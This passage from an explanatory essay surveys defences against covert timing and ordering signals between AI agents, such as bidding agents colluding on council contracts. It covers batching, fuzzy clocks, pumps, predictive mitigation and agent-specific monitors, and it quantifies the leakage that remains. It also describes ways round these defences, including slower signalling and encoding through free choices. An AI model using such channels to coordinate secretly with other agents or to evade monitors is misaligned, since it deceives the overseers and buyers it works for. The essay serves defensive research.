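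The council could not use a probe itself because it has no access to the suppliers' models. Oxford Engineering notes that developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone running an open-weight model. If both suppliers used the same developer's model, that developer could examine both agents, which neither supplier could do alone.

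## How can timing and ordering signals be limited?

A platform can limit these signals by controlling when and in what order actions appear, or by hiding the actions from other agents. The council could immediately start withholding arrival times until bidding closes. Agent B would then have to set its price before learning whether A had bid on Monday. The council could make this change without proving, or even suspecting, that the agents were signalling.

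### One minute with sixty slots

Suppose a website lets an agent act at most once a minute, in any of 60 one-second slots, and shows other agents when it acted. Counting silence, the agent has 61 options, which can carry up to 5.9 bits. If the website holds every action until the end of the minute, other agents see only whether the agent acted, so the signal falls to at most 1 bit. This delays actions by about 30 seconds on average.

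To remove the last bit, the website would have to show an action every minute, adding a dummy one whenever the agent was silent. That could work for status messages, but a dummy bid or purchase would have real consequences. The council could instead require every supplier to answer every invitation with a price or a refusal, and it could keep the answers sealed until the deadline.

A random delay slows actions about as much as a fixed release time but removes less of the signal. Suppose the website holds each action for 0 to 59 seconds, chosen at random. An action taken at second 0 will appear between seconds 0 and 59, and one taken at second 59 will appear between seconds 59 and 118. These ranges share only one second, so an observer can be certain which of the two times the agent chose 59 times out of 60. If the agent can also stay silent as a third option, it can still send about 1.6 bits.

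| Measure | Bits left in a single minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | None |
| Random delay of 0 to 59 seconds | 1.6 | 30 seconds |
| Release at the end of the minute | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Release at the end of the minute, with dummy actions | 0 | 30 seconds |

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, compared two ways to limit timing signals in software that checks everything an agent sends. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the mutual information to zero.

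The figure of zero applies to an agent that sends fast enough to keep a message waiting at all times. The software enforces only a minimum gap between messages, so a slower agent could leave longer gaps unless dummy messages filled them, and those are off by default. Metere also accepts that the choice between sending and not sending always leaks one bit. Fixed pacing is also off by default, because it makes users wait.

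The agent can also get around batching by signalling more slowly. With one-minute batches, it can still choose in which of an hour's 60 minutes to act. That choice again carries 5.9 bits, but sending them now takes an hour instead of a minute. Batches shorter than the bidding period can still reveal whether the agent acted on Monday or Friday, so the council would have to hold everything back until the deadline to hide that choice.

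### Order, rate and visibility

A batch of several actions can still carry information in its order. The platform can remove this information by sorting the actions by a fixed rule or shuffling them. Metere tested sorting on batches of four images, whose 24 possible orders can carry 4.6 bits. The software sorted the images by their hashes, fingerprints calculated from each file's contents, which erased the sender's chosen order.

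A sender that can alter the files slightly may still be able to influence their hashes. A random shuffle by the platform avoids this, though outsiders can't check it as easily as a fixed rule. Either method destroys meaningful orders, such as the page order of a report, so Metere's software leaves a sequence alone if a trusted program has signed it. The council would lose nothing by listing A's ten bids by contract number, which would remove up to 21.8 bits. The number of actions in a batch remains visible, and if an agent may take between zero and five, that number alone can carry 2.6 bits.

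Rate limits are weaker than they look because an agent can still send information by choosing when to act. An agent limited to one action an hour can convey 11.8 bits by choosing the second in which it acts. If the platform also releases actions only on the hour, the agent can convey just one bit an hour, by acting or not acting. These limits mainly hinder busy, honest agents, since one that needs thousands of tool calls a day cannot work at that pace.

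Agents that cannot see one another's actions cannot signal through them, whatever code they use. But hiding actions also prevents useful reactions, such as skipping a job that another agent has already started. The protection lasts only until the platform publishes information about those actions. Fuelwatch hid next-day petrol prices in Perth, yet BP could still lead by raising its own prices a day early. The council has to announce who won each contract and at what price, so A could use this month's bids to signal its plans for next month's.

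A platform may also overlook something it reveals, as happened with OpenAI's service for installing software.

### Taking away the receiver's clock

Computer security engineers faced these choices decades before AI agents existed. One approach was to make the receiver's clock unreliable rather than restrict the sender. Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, called this "fuzzy time" and built it into a secure operating-system kernel for the company's VAX computers.

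Hu was worried about a channel that ran through a bus, a memory connection shared by several processors. Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that a program with access to secrets could flood the bus with requests for a millisecond to send a 1, or leave it idle to send a 0. A second program would detect the signal by checking whether its own requests slowed down. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

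The receiving program needs a clock to mark each millisecond. Hu's kernel therefore held back every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal or a message that the disk had finished a job. It delivered these events together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, so the receiver could take only 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender also could not match its signals to the readings, because it could not detect when they took place. The sender could encode more information in each reading by using more levels of traffic, but this would recover little of the lost capacity.

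Hu reported that fewer than ten bits per second could still get through. Gray notes that this figure came from building a sender and a receiver and measuring their speed. Such a test proves that the channel can carry at least that much, but a better-designed pair might send more. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the capacity, because even a tenth of a second would involve 2¹⁰⁰ possible signals. Gray's caution was justified, since Trostle (1993) later analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

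Fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of the processor's capacity in benchmark tests. Gray adds that nobody had analysed how much it slowed responses, and that programs that need accurate time could not use it. Gray's alternative gives every program an accurate clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds. At each tick, a random bit decides whether the bus runs in a fast mode or a secure one. More time in secure mode reduces leakage but slows the machine, and running only in secure mode closes the channel. The trade-off between leakage and speed can be calculated exactly.

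Fuzzy time may suit language-model agents better than it suited computers, because a model relies on its harness for the time. A harness that rounded every time to the nearest hour could make fine timing hard to read and harder to produce. But an agent that has to meet deadlines needs to know the date, which is enough for B to recognise a Monday bid.

### A go-between that sets the pace

A sender can sometimes signal through its reaction time. Suppose an unclassified computer sends files to a classified one, which confirms that each file has arrived. The confirmations contain no classified text, but a malicious program on the classified computer can convey information by confirming quickly or slowly.

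*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) proposes placing a trusted device, the pump, between an unclassified computer and a secret one. The pump stores files from the unclassified computer in a buffer and confirms them itself after a random delay. The average delay follows the secret computer's average response time over its recent confirmations. The unclassified computer therefore adapts to the secret computer's long-run pace but receives very little information about any single response.

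Let O be the shortest time in which a confirmation can arrive, and n the number of files the buffer holds. Kang and Moskowitz compare two limits:

ordinary confirmations: 1/O bits per second

with the pump: 1/(nO) bits per second

If O is a hundredth of a second, the ordinary method could leak up to 100 bits per second. A pump with room for 50 files would reduce that maximum to 2 bits per second.

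They chose exponentially distributed delays partly because these have no upper limit. If there were a maximum delay, a sender could wait longer than that to send a signal the noise could not hide. The 60-slot example has this weakness, since its first and last slots are almost as far apart as the longest delay.

The pump should add almost no delay when nobody is signalling, because the sender would have to wait for a slow receiver anyway. This claim is based on the design, as Kang and Moskowitz had not yet run the simulations they planned. The limit also rests partly on judgement. They worked through three ways of exploiting the pump, and for the most complicated one they wrote that they "feel" the limit still holds.

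### Keeping to a predicted schedule

A fixed pace wastes time when the right pace is unknown. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a mitigator that predicts when a program's outputs will be ready and releases them on that schedule, holding back any that are ready early. Zhang, Askarov and Myers explain in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that only the number of outputs reveals anything as long as they keep to the schedule.

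When an output is late, the observer learns something from the miss, and the mitigator makes a new prediction. To limit the leak, each miss should slow later outputs. Suppose the mitigator starts with one output a minute and doubles the interval after every miss. Ten misses take at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 minutes, and an eleventh would not fit into a day of 1,440 minutes. Each of the ten can happen in one of at most 1,440 minutes or not at all, so together they carry at most 10 × log₂ 1,441, or about 105 bits. If the agent could act or stay silent every minute without being slowed down, it could send 1,440 bits a day.

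An agent that often misses predictions is slowed severely, because after ten misses it can release only one output every 17 hours. Agents that work in bursts and then reason for a while would miss many predictions without intending to signal. Askarov and colleagues showed that mitigators of this general kind can meet any chosen limit on leakage, but a stricter limit makes the system slower.

A limit on total leakage also does not protect every secret equally, because average leakage can be low even when timing fully reveals a few inputs. Wei, Harris and colleagues examined predictive mitigation and fuzzy clocks on ordinary programs and found the protection insufficient and unpredictably uneven. They measure "tail victims", the share of secret inputs that still have the worst leakage after the defence is in place.

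Defences can also become less effective over time. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of timing measurements on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. They say such proofs cannot yet cover timing channels, so engineers have to measure them. For AI agents, a new model, harness or provider changes the delays, which is a reason to measure again.

### One bit per second

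The pump was partly a response to a blunter remedy, slowing confirmations until the channel meets an official limit. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book, set out such limits. It considered a covert channel's rate high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A rate below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Systems were also supposed to be able to audit channels that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

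Kang and Moskowitz objected that slowing a connection to meet such a limit penalises everyone who uses it honestly. The limits also still allowed a patient thief to steal useful data. At 1 bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key can be sent in about two minutes, and 10,800 characters of ordinary text in a day.

Rate limits work less well against coordination than against leaks. The harm from a leaked archive grows with the number of pages, so it makes sense to limit the rate. But the road suppliers need only twenty bits a year to divide up the council's contracts, which is about 1.6 million times slower than the rate the Orange Book accepted. In a market, it would be more useful to cap how many bits reach a rival before it has to commit to each decision. For sealed bids on a single contract, that cap can be zero.

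### Hesitation at the bridge table

Contract bridge has long had rules against timing signals, since partners may exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play. A player who thinks for half a minute and then passes shows that the decision was close. This is usually an unintentional leak, or side channel, but a dishonest pair could use pauses as a code.

The laws of bridge limit timing signals by restricting the receiver. Suppose North hesitates before passing, which suggests a fairly strong hand, and South could reasonably either pass or bid. South may not bid if the hesitation made bidding more attractive. If South does so and gains by it, the tournament director can adjust the score. The director does not have to decide whether North hesitated on purpose, so the rule works against both side channels and covert channels. Opponents may draw conclusions from a hesitation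 at their own risk, but players may not hesitate in order to mislead them, which would resemble spoofing on a small scale.

A similar rule for the council would forbid B from using A's arrival times. It would be harder to enforce because the council does not know B's costs, whereas a bridge director can ask other good players what they would have done with South's cards.

Bridge tournaments also use measures that resemble fixed release times. After certain high bids, the next player has to pause for about ten seconds, even if they have nothing to think about. At many top events, a screen runs diagonally across the table, so that each player can see one opponent but not their partner. The two players on one side of the screen pass their bids through together on a tray. If the tray is late, the players on the other side cannot easily tell which of the two was thinking.

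Even with screens, a long delay shows that somebody had a problem, and the bidding may suggest who it was. Screens also leave other channels open. In 2015, players who had studied videos of tournaments with screens accused several leading pairs of signalling by how they placed cards or equipment on the table. The evidence for screens comes from how they work and from long experience, which is weaker than a measured reduction in information.

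### Auctions ten times a second

Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who reacts to news a thousandth of a second sooner gets the better price. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill all matching orders at a single price. An order would gain no advantage by arriving earlier within the interval.

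Suppose one trader reacts to news a millisecond faster than another. In a continuous market, the faster one always wins. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the difference matters only if the deadline falls between the two orders, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise, they compete on price.

Budish, Cramton and Shim supported their proposal for batch auctions with a model and with trading data. In the data, they looked for moments when the prices of S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same share index were briefly out of line, so that a quick trader could profit. The median length of these moments fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit from each stayed about the same, so faster technology had sped up the race between traders without ending it. The data are good evidence of the problem, but the claim that batch auctions solve it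 rests on the model. The researchers did not test secret coordination with either the model or the data.

Auctions every tenth of a second would remove the order of arrival within each interval but would not block slower signals. In the JPMorgan trader's silver orders, 3.7 seconds, or about 37 auctions, passed between the first sale offer and the first cancellation. Other traders would still have had time to see the false demand in one auction and react in the next. Longer intervals would make this harder, but investors would have to wait longer to trade.

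### Defences built for AI agents

*AgenticOS* combines several of these measures in one design. The operating system would collect agents' outside requests and release them in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes and limit how often each agent could act. For sensitive work, it would also confine outputs to fixed templates. The aim is to leave only slow channels that auditors can model and watch, such as whether an agent makes a request at all. *AgenticOS* reports no measurements of the design and acknowledges that fixed windows may add delay.

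In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) tried to certify a limit on leakage. A small checking program decides whether each message may enter the agents' shared record. It puts each message's fields in a standard order, rejects unapproved alternatives and requires a cryptographic proof that the agent followed the rules. Public random numbers settle choices between equally good options, so the agent cannot use those choices as a code.

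The certified limit has two parts:

total leakage ≤ leakage through permitted content + leftover leakage.

The leftover term covers whatever the checker does not control in timing, tool use, the choice of word fragments and effects on the outside world. The operator has to supply a number for it. If the operator allows a tenth of a bit per message for timing, 200 messages could leak 20 bits, enough for a year of road contracts, without breaking the guarantee. The allowance for timing is an explicit assumption that the mathematics does not prove.

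Tailor also proved that an agent can leak information through its free choices. If an agent may pick any of four equally acceptable plans, its pick can convey two bits each time, however tidy the message is.

In the strictest tests, a program that tried to recover the agents' hidden information did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and the estimated leakage was at most 0.0636 bits. In broader tests with small open-weight models, the same kind of program beat that baseline by about 35 percentage points in negotiation and planning tasks, compared with 2 in summarising. In a separate comparison, a much simpler checker that only enforced a fixed message format also kept the program's advantage over the baseline at zero. The experiments therefore support strict formats more clearly than they support the proofs. Proving every message took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn,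 which is too slow for most conversations. When the system proved only about one turn in six, the others took less than a millisecond.

The best measured result against leaks through agents' ordinary actions comes from Liang and colleagues. A hostile website in their study could work out what a user had asked by watching which links the user's agent followed. Four existing defences, which filter content, check actions against the task or track sensitive data, hardly affected it. Their own defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, works in three steps:

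1. When the agent opens a page, the software fetches everything the page links to, whatever the user asked.
2. The agent reads and chooses among these local copies, so the website does not see its choices.
3. If the agent needs more, the software mixes the necessary pages with randomly chosen ones and fetches them in batches, in random order.

The study scored the website's reconstructions by F1, which combines precision (the share of its guesses that were right) with recall (the share of the truth it found). For user queries, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.39 because precision dropped from 0.87 to 0.29, while recall barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.91. The website still collected nearly all the right concepts but could no longer distinguish them from the wrong ones. A website that adapted its method to the decoys might do better.

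The agents fetched 27.9 pages per query instead of 6.5, and the time their models took rose from 224 to 285 seconds. Users would see a moderate slowdown, but websites would have to serve more than four times as many pages.

An agent could still signal by choosing which page to open first or when to start, which Liang and colleagues did not test. Decoys also work only for actions that take few resources and change nothing. An agent can hide which page it needs by fetching twenty it does not need, but supplier A's agent cannot hide its interest in one road by bidding low on nineteen others.
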